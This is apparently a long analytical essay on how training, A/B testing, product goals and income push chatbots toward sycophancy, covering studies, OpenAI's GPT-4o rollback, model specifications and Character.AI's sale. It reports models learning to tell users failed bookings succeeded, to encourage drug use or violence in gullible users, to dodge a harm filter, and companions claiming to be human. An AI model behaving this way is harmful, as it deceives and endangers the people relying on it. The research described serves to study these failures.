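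Finished models deferred to users much more after they had already given an answer. When a user included "I think the answer is X" with the question, most models adopted X on 12–52% of the questions they knew the answer to. This rose to 61–100% when the user said it in reply to the model's answer. Several models gave up their firmest answers almost as readily as their least firm ones, so they were complying with the user's disagreement rather than weighing it as evidence.

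The results of Yao and colleagues and of Yang and colleagues seem to conflict on base models. Llama 3.1, the base model of Tülu 3, gave way to rebuttals 59% of the time in the first study, but to a bare expression of doubt at most about 20% of the time in the second. That rate rose to about half when the user named an alternative answer. The rebuttals in the first study also proposed answers and added arguments, which probably explains most of the difference.

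The two explanations are therefore compatible. Models can be sycophantic without preference training, and in small open models it is probably not the main source of sycophancy. Training on people's preferences can still make an already agreeable model more sycophantic, especially when a provider relies on its own users' approval. How much this training contributes in the largest commercial models is unknown because no provider has published comparable tests of each training stage.

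### Learning which users to exploit

Ordinary preference data puts fairly mild pressure on models. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when training optimises much harder for users' thumbs-up ratings and some users reward harmful answers. Language models simulated all the users, predicting how each would rate an answer and, in some settings, writing their replies.

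The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which trains a model on individual answers labelled good or bad and so suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In each round, the current model talked to simulated users, and the researchers trained it on the best- and worst-rated conversations. They then used the updated model in the next round.

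The conversations covered therapy-like talk, bookings, advice on risky actions and politics. In the booking conversations, the tool failed but users could not see this, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In the therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted to hear that these were fine. This behaviour appeared within a few rounds.

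At first, every simulated user rewarded bad answers, which is unrealistic, so Williams and colleagues reduced the share of exploitable users in the therapy-like conversations to as little as 2%. Background text implied that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the exploitable users and gave the rest appropriate advice. Treating the groups differently received the highest reward because they rated different answers highly and the text let the model tell them apart. The effect persisted when the text marked the groups by something other than gullibility.

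Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change. When 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model scored the same as the original. When the researchers let a similarly trained model write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

The remedies worked unevenly:

- **Adding safety data.** Even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data, harmful behaviour fell only a little. Benchmark scores improved, however, so the model looked safer than it was.
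- **Filtering with an AI judge.** GPT-4o-mini removed conversations that it considered harmful. This often helped, but some harmful behaviour survived because the model learned from borderline cases that passed the filter. In the booking conversations, the model stopped lying about success and learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.
- **Using the removed conversations as bad examples.** This was no clear improvement on simply leaving them out.

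The basic effect also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, up to 27 billion parameters. Williams and colleagues also cite evidence from real people. In a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, training on human feedback led models to mislead annotators about factual and coding questions. This study supports the general mechanism but not the targeting of particular users, since a model usually has no information about its annotators.

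The simulated users may be unrealistic. In a later study, *PRISM-X* (2026), real people were less sycophantic than the models they talked to, while simulated users were more sycophantic than the models. The direction of influence also differed, so simulated conversations may become less realistic as they go on. A simulated user who is too easily pleased would make manipulation seem better at winning approval than it is. The researchers also chose the 2% figure as a setting, not as an estimate of how many people would reward harmful advice.

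Training on real users has so far produced milder results. The models that Han and colleagues trained on heart reactions said goodbye more often, which is a harmless way of exploiting feedback. OpenAI's April 2025 update made its model flatter people widely enough for users to notice. Neither account compares how the model treated vulnerable users and others. Williams and colleagues showed that a model can learn to target vulnerable users, but there is no public evidence that this has happened in a real product.

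### The effects of memory and emotion

A chatbot with memory has information that could distinguish users in this way. That information makes models more agreeable even without further training.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement, each written for an invented person. Putting a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7.0 percentage points on average. The rate rose in every model, and the increase ranged from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference.

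Long conversations had a smaller effect. A long personal conversation without a profile raised inappropriate agreement by 1.7 to 2.6 points, even when the conversation was with a different person. An equally long conversation about science and mathematics lowered it by 1.5 points, so length alone does not explain the increase. When the scientific conversation came between the profile and the message, the combined increase was only 2.4 points. These figures measure how sensitive models are to tidy, explicit profiles. Real memories are often patchy or out of date, so their effect could be quite different.

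Emotional information also affects how models respond. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Each model first judged a post as a story about an unnamed narrator, then replied to the same text as a message from the user. When they had judged the narrator to be in the wrong, Claude Sonnet 4.5 withheld that judgment from the user in 28% of cases and Llama 3.3 in 46%. The other models fell in between. Some of the difference between the judgments and the replies may arise because only the first version explicitly asked for an evaluation.

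Li and colleagues kept the user's message the same and added a note saying that the user had recently been feeling a certain emotion. Mentioning loneliness increased how often models withheld criticism by an average of 12.9 percentage points, and mentioning distress increased it by 10.3. Mentioning joy also increased it, by 7.8 points, so part of the effect seems to come from mentioning any emotion. Claude was among the least affected when the note was in the system prompt, but its rate rose by 16 points when users said in the conversation that they were distressed.

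Models often responded to emotion by avoiding the issue. On posts expressing unpopular opinions, a note that the user was angry made GPT-4o 63 percentage points more likely to replace disagreement with no position, though this figure is based on only the 40 or so posts it had disagreed with. A test that checks only for explicit agreement would miss this. If the woman with the job mentions that she has been lonely, she might get a warm reply about how hard work can be, with nothing about her savings. Holding back criticism can be ordinary tact, and a single reply does not show whether the chatbot would have raised the problem later, but many people ask only once before acting.

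Developers can also choose to make models warm. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher in which models became more likely to agree with false beliefs when users expressed sadness. Fine-tuning the models to be warm strengthened the effect.

### What this means for rules on training

A rule against training on users' reactions would remove only one of several sources of sycophancy. A provider could comply fully and still release a sycophantic model because of the answers it chose for supervised fine-tuning or the user profiles it stores. The rule could still be worthwhile, since relying heavily on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can quickly make a chatbot worse.

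Replacing human judges with AI judges may not solve the problem either. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for feedback based on explicit rules or other models, which need not inherit annotators' biases. To test what can go wrong, Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour sycophancy, including supportiveness and social harmony. They then had Claude write grading instructions for each value. Their request did not mention sycophancy, but the instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that validated the user's views.

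They then trained a small Llama model on the judge's scores. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the instructions favoured these values, 36.9% when they favoured the opposite, and 37.9% with neutral instructions. The effect is small, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Still, the experiment shows that a developer can unintentionally make a model more sycophantic without training it on user approval.

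Yang and colleagues argue that blaming preferences shifts responsibility from developers to users, although developers gain from the extra engagement. Developers would be responsible even if preferences were the main cause, because they choose whose judgments to collect, how to ask for them and how much weight to give them. The gap between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment suggests that these choices matter a lot.

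A rule about the finished chatbot's behaviour would cover all of these causes if the tests resembled real use. The tests would need to include some users who object to an answer, some with stored profiles and some who say they are lonely. Even then, a model like the one Williams and colleagues trained could pass if the invented users did not resemble the people it had learned to exploit. Only the provider has the training conversations that would show who those people are.

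## How A/B tests choose the version that is released

A provider that doesn't train on users' reactions can still optimise for them by releasing whichever candidate model brings the most users back in A/B tests.

### Ten candidates, five releases

Suppose a provider trains ten candidate versions with no engagement signal in the reward. Their training data and settings differ, so the candidates still differ a little, including in how often they praise users without good reason. The average is 10% of replies, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between candidates. The share of users who return the next day also varies, and its correlation with the rate of unearned praise is 0.5. The provider compares only the return rates and releases the candidate with the highest one.

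If both quantities follow bell curves, the winner's return rate will on average be 1.54 standard deviations above the mean of the ten. The expected rise in unearned praise is then

1.54 × 0.5 × 2 ≈ 1.5 percentage points

The released model therefore gives unearned praise in about 11.5% of replies, which few users would notice. If the developers build each new set of ten candidates from the previous winner, and each set varies as much as the first, the rate rises to about 13% in the second winner and nearly 18% in the fifth. This happens even though nobody at the company has decided to make the model more flattering and training has never rewarded praise.

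Noise in real A/B tests slows the drift. If half the variance in measured return rates is chance, praise rises by 1.1 percentage points per release and reaches about 15% after five releases. Testing more candidates speeds up the drift less than adding releases does, because even the best of a hundred candidates is only about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Other tests limit the drift only if they measure praise or something related to it. Rejecting every candidate with praise above 12% would cap it at that level, but rejecting candidates that are bad at maths would not stop it from rising.

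These numbers are invented, but OpenAI has released at least one update because users preferred it. In the August 2024 entry of its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI wrote that experiments and feedback had shown that users "tend to prefer" a new version of GPT-4o. It said it wanted to describe exactly how the responses differed, but that measuring this was still a research problem. In March 2026, OpenAI reduced "teaser-style phrasing", such as "You'll never believe…", in GPT-5.3 Instant. It did not explain where the habit came from. Selection for longer conversations would favour such a habit, but a model could also pick it up from the text it imitates.

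### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI published its own account of the GPT-4o update a week after releasing it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), adds interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

Engineers built many versions of GPT-4o, then ran A/B tests on the handful that had scored highest on intelligence and safety tests. Four employees told the Times that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

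HH still had to pass a "vibe check" by Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team had helped turn a cautious chatbot into a friendly one, but its members found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. They set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy.

In its milder account, OpenAI concedes that some expert testers felt the behaviour was "slightly off", but maintains that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. The two accounts could both be true if the discussion on Slack never became a formal finding. In both, OpenAI based its decision on the favourable numbers despite the unfavourable impression.

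The rollout began on 24 April and finished on 25 April. That day's release note mentioned better memory and problem-solving, along with "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive in conversation. It did not mention that OpenAI had added users' thumbs ratings as a training reward.

Complaints began at once. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring GG, the previous version from late March.

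GG was sycophantic too. Sam Altman wrote publicly that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too flattering, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding. The company adjusted GG's system prompt, but later acknowledged that system prompts affect a model's output less than post-training does. GPT-4o remained the default until August. When a provider releases a new personality and improved skills in a single model, it cannot easily withdraw the personality and keep the skills.

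This case does not show the effect of the A/B test alone, because users' approval had also influenced training. The Times reports that staff traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI attributes it to several changes, including changes involving memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial when tested alone. Either way, training had probably made some candidates more flattering, and the A/B test then favoured one of them.

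### Why no check blocked the release

| Check | What it could detect | What happened with HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Poor results on fixed sets of prompts covering maths, coding, chat and personality | Results generally looked good, but no launch test tracked sycophancy |
| Safety evaluations | Help for malicious users, and bad answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Flattery of ordinary users fell outside their main focus |
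| Frontier-risk tests and red teaming | Severe dangers, such as help with bioweapons or cyberattacks | OpenAI used these for potential frontier models and risky new products, not for routine changes of personality |
| Vibe checks | Anything that experienced testers found odd | Testers had doubts, but these did not block the launch |
| A/B test | Changes in thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use | Users liked HH |

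OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, and OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged it. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of its launch process.

As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, the A/B test worked. It showed that the people who tried HH liked it, and OpenAI has never published evidence that the average user felt otherwise. The mistake was to treat this result as evidence that HH was good for its users.

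### What OpenAI promised and what it did

In its first statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, without explaining how it would measure this. The fuller account of 2 May made more specific commitments:

- to treat problems of behaviour, including personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good;
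- to add sycophancy tests to the launch process;
- to give hands-on testing more weight, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model before launch;
- to announce even subtle updates, and to explain their known limitations.

OpenAI acted quickly on the sycophancy tests. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for the model that replaced GPT-4o, gives sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model (lower is better). In early A/B tests with GPT-5, sycophantic replies were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. This fall in live traffic is better evidence than the scores on OpenAI's own fixed test, where some improvement was expected because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a training reward. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the improvement was large but warns that training against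 visible flattery may eventually produce flattery that users do not notice.

GPT-5 came with a router that decides which model answers each message. OpenAI still used users' preferences to train the router continuously, along with other signals such as their switches between models.

Later documents focus more on emotional dependence. In October 2025, OpenAI updated its default model with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update cut unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65–80%. At the same time, the company introduced a test for emotional reliance.

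OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the models that ChatGPT began using in August 2026, includes this kind of test but none for sycophancy, so outsiders cannot tell whether those models are more or less sycophantic than GPT-5. The emotional tests use simulated users that try to draw out bad replies over a long conversation. The table shows the percentage of replies that broke OpenAI's policies.

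| Model | Emotional reliance | Mental health | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 1.3 | 1.6 | 18.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 3.5 | 0.4 | 16.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 1.2 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 1.1 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 3.9 | 1.9 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 3.5 | 2.3 | 8.9 |

These conversations are deliberately difficult, so the rates in ordinary use should be much lower. On self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol failed three times as often as the model it replaced, a difference OpenAI calls statistically significant. The company released it anyway because online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable responses. It said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

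This is uncomfortably close to what OpenAI had promised to stop doing. An important difference is that the live test in April 2025 measured what users liked, while in 2026 OpenAI looked for bad responses. That is a much better reason for overruling an offline test. But conversations about self-harm are a small part of ordinary traffic, and the system card does not report how many the experiments included, so it is hard to judge how reassuring the results are.

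According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the next major model, Astra, improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all three areas. OpenAI also required Astra models to pass alignment tests before staff could use them widely as coding agents. A model's behaviour can therefore now block at least some of its uses, although OpenAI introduced this rule because of Astra's hacking ability, not its manner with users.

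OpenAI has only partly kept its promise of fuller release notes. It now announces small changes of tone that it might once have left out, and in June 2025 it listed the known faults of a new voice mode. That month it also disclosed that it was withdrawing a week-old update to another model, o4-mini, after automated monitoring detected more flagged content. But in its May 2026 note on GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI calls the new style easier to read and more natural, and gives no limitations of that style. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends thinking at its Standard and Light settings, because users preferred faster answers. It mentioned this in the notes only under 4 February, when it corrected an accidental cut to a setting meant for longer thinking.

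### GPT-5 and the fight over GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-5 was less validating, and many people found it cold. Within days, protests under the hashtag #Keep4o led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, and 13% described relying on it for work. Many users also objected to losing the choice of model. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their grief in public, so the percentages describe these protesters, not ChatGPT users in general.

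OpenAI then made GPT-5 friendlier. In its announcement, quoted in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, the company promised touches such as "Good question" and reported no rise in sycophancy in internal tests. In October Turley told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and circulated a memo that included a target for growth in daily use. OpenAI (2026) later wrote that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust the chatbot's warmth and enthusiasm.

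With these options in place, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. This figure probably understates demand. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima, points out that GPT-4o was available only to people paying at least $20 a month, who had to select it from a submenu for every new chat.

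According to the article, OpenAI officials also said in internal meetings that they had found it difficult to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm, a reason for retiring it that the company's notice leaves out. By then OpenAI faced 13 lawsuits over suicides, mental breakdowns and other harms among ChatGPT users. Other users credited GPT-4o with keeping them alive, and more than 20,000 people signed petitions over its retirement. Some users tried to build copies of it using the access that OpenAI still offered to developers (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

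### User preference as a guide

People who missed GPT-4o often said that its successors lacked empathy. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested this by sending the same scripted messages to GPT-4o, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini in 14 emotionally difficult scenarios. An AI judge scored 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. Average empathy was almost identical, at 8.73 for GPT-4o and 8.83 for GPT-5-mini. GPT-5-mini was better at recognising a crisis, scoring 9.20 against 8.41, but somewhat worse at avoiding advice best left to professionals, scoring 9.28 against 9.70. In a scenario where a minor disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognising the crisis fell as low as 3.6.

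The protesters may still have noticed a real difference, such as a change in tone or in how readily the model agreed with them, that the empathy score does not measure. The judge is the researchers' own product, the empathy scores are close to the top of the scale, and a script cannot reproduce months of shared history. But the result suggests that a model can be much better at something vital without its users liking it more, since most of them never have a conversation where it matters.

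An A/B test has the same weakness. Suppose a new version seriously harms one user in a thousand, and 100,000 people try it. Even if all 100 harmed users stopped using it, the return rate would fall by only 0.1 percentage points. If about half of users normally return, chance alone produces differences of around 0.2 points between two groups of that size, so the test would probably miss the harm. If the harmed users became dependent and came back more often, their visits would count in the new version's favour.

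Complaints worked better than ratings in April 2025 because users explained what was wrong. A user might give HH a thumbs-up because the answer was useful or because it was flattering, while a post mocking the soggy cereal cafe left little doubt that flattery was the problem. But complaints come only from people who care enough to write, and within four months they were pushing OpenAI back towards a model it knew to be sycophantic.

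Protesters fairly objected that OpenAI had chosen the chatbot's warmth for them. Letting users set it answers that objection, but it also lets the people most drawn to validation turn the warmth up. A provider that judges the feature by return visits will then consider it a success.

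## Who sets the targets inside companies

People at the provider choose how to measure success, such as judging a warmth setting by return visits. Executives and product heads set goals for growth and income, and researchers turn those goals into reward signals and weights. Behaviour teams write specifications such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Users can then adjust only what the provider allows. OpenAI is the best-documented case, partly because it publishes a lot and its staff talk to reporters.

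| Who decides | What they choose at OpenAI | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Executives and product heads | Goals for users and revenue, and which version to release | General aims; most of the numbers come from leaks |
| Researchers | Reward signals and how much each counts | A list of signals, without the weights |
| Behaviour and policy staff | The rules in the Model Spec | The public text and some test results |
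| Users | Personality, warmth and custom instructions | The options, which OpenAI writes, along with the default |

These groups don't have equal power. In April 2025 the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had doubts about the flattering update, but OpenAI gave more weight to the product team's numbers.

### OpenAI's stated aim and its growth goals

OpenAI began to measure use closely only after ChatGPT had become a hit. Nick Turley told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. This was controversial. Until then, staff had cared whether a demonstration impressed people, and some asked why it would matter if anyone used the product.

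In August 2025, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. It also tracks how often people come back, and treats regular returns as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. In the same post, OpenAI introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions and promised that ChatGPT would help users weigh the pros and cons of personal decisions, such as whether to leave a boyfriend, instead of giving an answer.

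Two months later Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. ChatGPT already had hundreds of millions of daily users, so this meant adding at least ten million more in about ten weeks.

On 1 December 2025 Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. He called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other work, including AI agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Newsday reported that the priorities included speed, reliability and personalisation. They also included better use of user signals, the one-click reactions that OpenAI had used to train GPT-4o.

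OpenAI missed its target of reaching one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), it also missed several monthly sales targets in 2026, after Anthropic gained ground among programmers and businesses, and was struggling to keep subscribers. ChatGPT has since passed one billion weekly users.

The growth goals don't strictly contradict the August statement, which openly includes return visits. But the daily-use goal had a numerical target and a deadline, while OpenAI has published neither for the share of users who leave having done what they came for. A team under pressure will probably prioritise daily use because missing that target would be easier to notice.

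The influence of such goals on training is harder to establish. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads* cites a report by The Information that engagement metrics were taking precedence in post-training at OpenAI, although the company's research is supposed to be separate from the rest of the business. The aim was reportedly to get people to log in daily, and some staff objected. About 630 of OpenAI's 3,000 employees had come from Meta, and an internal task force asked colleagues whether the company was becoming "too much like Meta". Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, had opposed the focus on user growth, which reportedly contributed to her departure.

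The Decoder's report is second-hand and rests on unnamed sources. Its own evidence, that ChatGPT now often ends replies with several suggestions for what to do next, is weak because annotators may simply like such suggestions. But the report is consistent with what insiders told the Wall Street Journal about GPT-4o, and a company can set a growth goal and let researchers discover which reward weights help meet it, without ordering them to train for engagement.

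### What the specifications require

OpenAI's rules for its models come from a much wider group than its growth goals do. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change. Dozens of people have written parts of it, and staff from research, product, safety, legal, communications and other functions give input. Representatives of several functions approve the final text. OpenAI usually aims to describe behaviour that its models should reach within about three months.

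Anthropic's equivalent is a constitution, which it published in its present form in January 2026. The two documents cover much of the same ground.

| Subject | OpenAI's Model Spec | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | OpenAI intends to optimise answers for users' benefit and not for "non-beneficial time-on-site" | Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, and not through compulsion |
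| Flattery | Avoiding sycophancy is a default | Claude should not flatter or be sycophantic |
| Dependence | A section added in October 2025 discourages isolation and emotional reliance on the chatbot | Reliance is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection; Claude should help lonely users find other support too |
| The company's income | The model must not pursue revenue or sell upgrades for OpenAI's sake | Claude should not value Anthropic's commercial success for its own sake |

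OpenAI's strictest rule here bans its models from pursuing revenue. The version of the rules published in October 2025 gives every instruction a level of authority and puts this ban at the top level, which neither developers nor users can override. In one example, a user on the free plan is short of money and curious about upgrading. The model should tell this user that the free plan may well be enough.

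The ban limits what a model may try to do, but it doesn't cover everything OpenAI does with the model. Suppose ten candidate models all give honest advice about subscriptions, and OpenAI releases the one whose users subscribe most. OpenAI has then optimised for revenue, even though none of the models pursued it. OpenAI's broader commitment about its own intentions covers this case, but the word "non-beneficial" leaves the company to judge which time on the site benefits the user. The Spec also describes only the model, not memory or other product features.

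OpenAI gives developers who build on its models broad freedom, on the theory that overly restrictive developers will lose customers. Developers can tell the model to promote their own products, so a companion built this way could have a quite different objective from ChatGPT, while still following OpenAI's fixed rules and usage policies.

Replika once ran on OpenAI's technology, and in 2020 some OpenAI staff wanted to end the arrangement because distraught users were relying on their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Other staff thought adults should be free to do as they liked. The companies eventually ended the arrangement, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some of the later harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

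*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces the five values around which OpenAI reorganised the Spec on 29 October 2026: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the new text's warning that a model which "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in the cases they did not anticipate. The model should consider how a user would respond to overlooked consequences or a chance to think, and raise these considerations where appropriate. But it should not treat its prediction of what she might eventually decide as her decision. In the job example, the chatbot should bring up her savings and then leave the choice to her.

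This describes well what the thumbs-up reward gets wrong, but the accompanying change in style rules could encourage flattery. OpenAI dropped most of its detailed style rules so that style would follow users' preferences more closely, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Much flattery is a matter of style, and a preference for warmth is easy to mistake for a wish to hear agreement. Mowshowitz, a blogger who has followed the Spec through several versions, finds the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice. He regrets the loss of sections on loving humanity and being curious, which he does not consider matters of style.

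He also sees a widening contrast with Anthropic, whose constitution relies more on character and virtue than on rules of action. Rules are easier for an outsider to test, because an answer either breaks a rule or doesn't. A description of character may extend better to situations no rule covers, but it's harder to prove that a company has failed to produce that character. Either document is weak evidence of how a finished chatbot behaves. OpenAI writes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, partly because training can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour.

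Other providers have disclosed much less. Google has short policy guidelines for its Gemini app, mostly about harmful content. In May 2025 xAI began publishing the system prompts for its Grok chatbot, which include some of Grok's instructions but nothing about its reward signals. Meta's rules for its chatbots became known in August 2025, when Reuters obtained a leaked internal document of more than 200 pages. The document allowed the chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children, and Meta removed those passages after the reporters asked about them. None of the three companies appears to have published rules on engagement and dependence as detailed as OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

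The large companion apps don't appear to have published a specification. Their users can find rules for their own conduct, but not what the provider wants the character to do when someone tries to leave or says they have nobody else. The apps differ even on basic honesty. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, describes asking several companions in November 2026 whether they were human. Pi said it was an AI, while characters on Character.AI and Kindroid said they were human, and one on Nastia claimed to be "fully flesh and blood". Some of these characters were playing a role, and an app may carry a disclaimer elsewhere on the screen, but the person asking has no published rule to compare the answer with.

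### How income shapes the targets

A monthly subscription rewards a provider for keeping people. Suppose each subscriber brings in $15 a month after costs, and a share r of subscribers renews each month. The expected income from a new subscriber is then

15 / (1 − r)

With 90% renewing, this is $150. With 92%, it is $187.50, a quarter more. Discounting future income, as OpenAI's new revenue measure does, lowers both figures, but a small change in renewals still has a large effect. The formula is the same whether a subscriber renews because ChatGPT does her accounts or because she can't sleep without talking to it.

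A flat fee at least gives the provider a reason not to prolong conversations, because each extra message adds to computing costs but brings in no revenue unless it makes the user more likely to renew. A provider funded by advertising can show more ads when users have more conversations.

OpenAI's ads currently bring in money at an annual rate of $1 billion, or roughly 90 cents for each of its approximately 1.1 billion weekly users who don't pay. A $20 monthly subscription brings in $240 a year, as much as about 260 free users. The comparison is rough, because many subscribers pay less and many free users see no ads, but it suggests that OpenAI still has a stronger incentive to sell subscriptions than ads.

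Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was once wary of advertising. In 2024 he said it was easy to imagine "dystopian visions" in which ChatGPT answers a question by recommending a product, and in June 2025 he said that letting payments alter the answers would destroy trust. The Decoder reported that by late 2025 OpenAI was considering whether to use ChatGPT's memory to personalise ads.

When OpenAI announced its advertising test in January 2026, it said ads would be labelled, kept separate from answers, and have no influence on them. Advertisers would not see conversations, and users could turn personalisation off. OpenAI would not show ads to people it believed were under 18, or near sensitive subjects such as mental health and politics. It also repeated that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

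Separating ads from answers addresses the danger Altman described. It does less to reduce the incentive to bring people back, because each answer is a chance to show an ad even if ads don't influence what it says. The promise about time spent is more relevant to that incentive, but it doesn't cover return visits, which OpenAI says it watches.

Anthropic drew the opposite conclusion. In a February 2026 post, *Claude is a space to think*, it promised to keep Claude free of ads. It argued that ads would create an incentive to maximise how long people spend with Claude and how often they return, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. It said it would explain its reasons if it later changed the policy. The policy costs Anthropic less than it would cost OpenAI, since Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and developers. But its argument against ads also applies, less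 strongly, to the subscriptions it sells.

Companion providers publish little about their income. *Character.AI Weighs Sale or New Funding Amid Legal and Cost Pressures* reports that Character.AI, then seeking a buyer or new funding at a valuation above $1 billion, projected revenue of $50 million a year from 20 million monthly users. That is $2.50 per user per year, while its operating costs were millions of dollars a month. The company had begun to add advertising partnerships and a video feed. Low income per user gives a companion provider a strong reason to seek more use, more subscribers, or some other way to make money from what users have told it.

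### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI had twenty million monthly users but could not stay solvent. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) records that it filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, the part of American law that lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganisation or sale. The company's assets included the app, the models and years of intimate conversations.

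Attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions on Character.ai's user data, but the 48-page draft sale contract included none of them, according to *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026).

On 14 November, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company incorporated one day earlier, as the opening bidder for the app and its user data, at $10 million. Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's backers secret. The judge refused, and the backer turned out to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, according to *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). By then, 42 attorneys general had moved to block the sale, saying the data covered more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million belonging to minors.

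Smirks and Pangs won the auction in early December. Character.AI's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) values the bid at over $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration". The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney is paying another $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. The court has yet to approve either deal, and a hearing is due on 7 and 8 December.

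Character.AI denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. It says that the new owner will run the platform, that chat histories will transfer so people can continue their conversations, and that no accounts of users under 18 will transfer. For many adults this is probably better than a shutdown, which would take away a character they have talked to for years, and some would surely have chosen it if asked.

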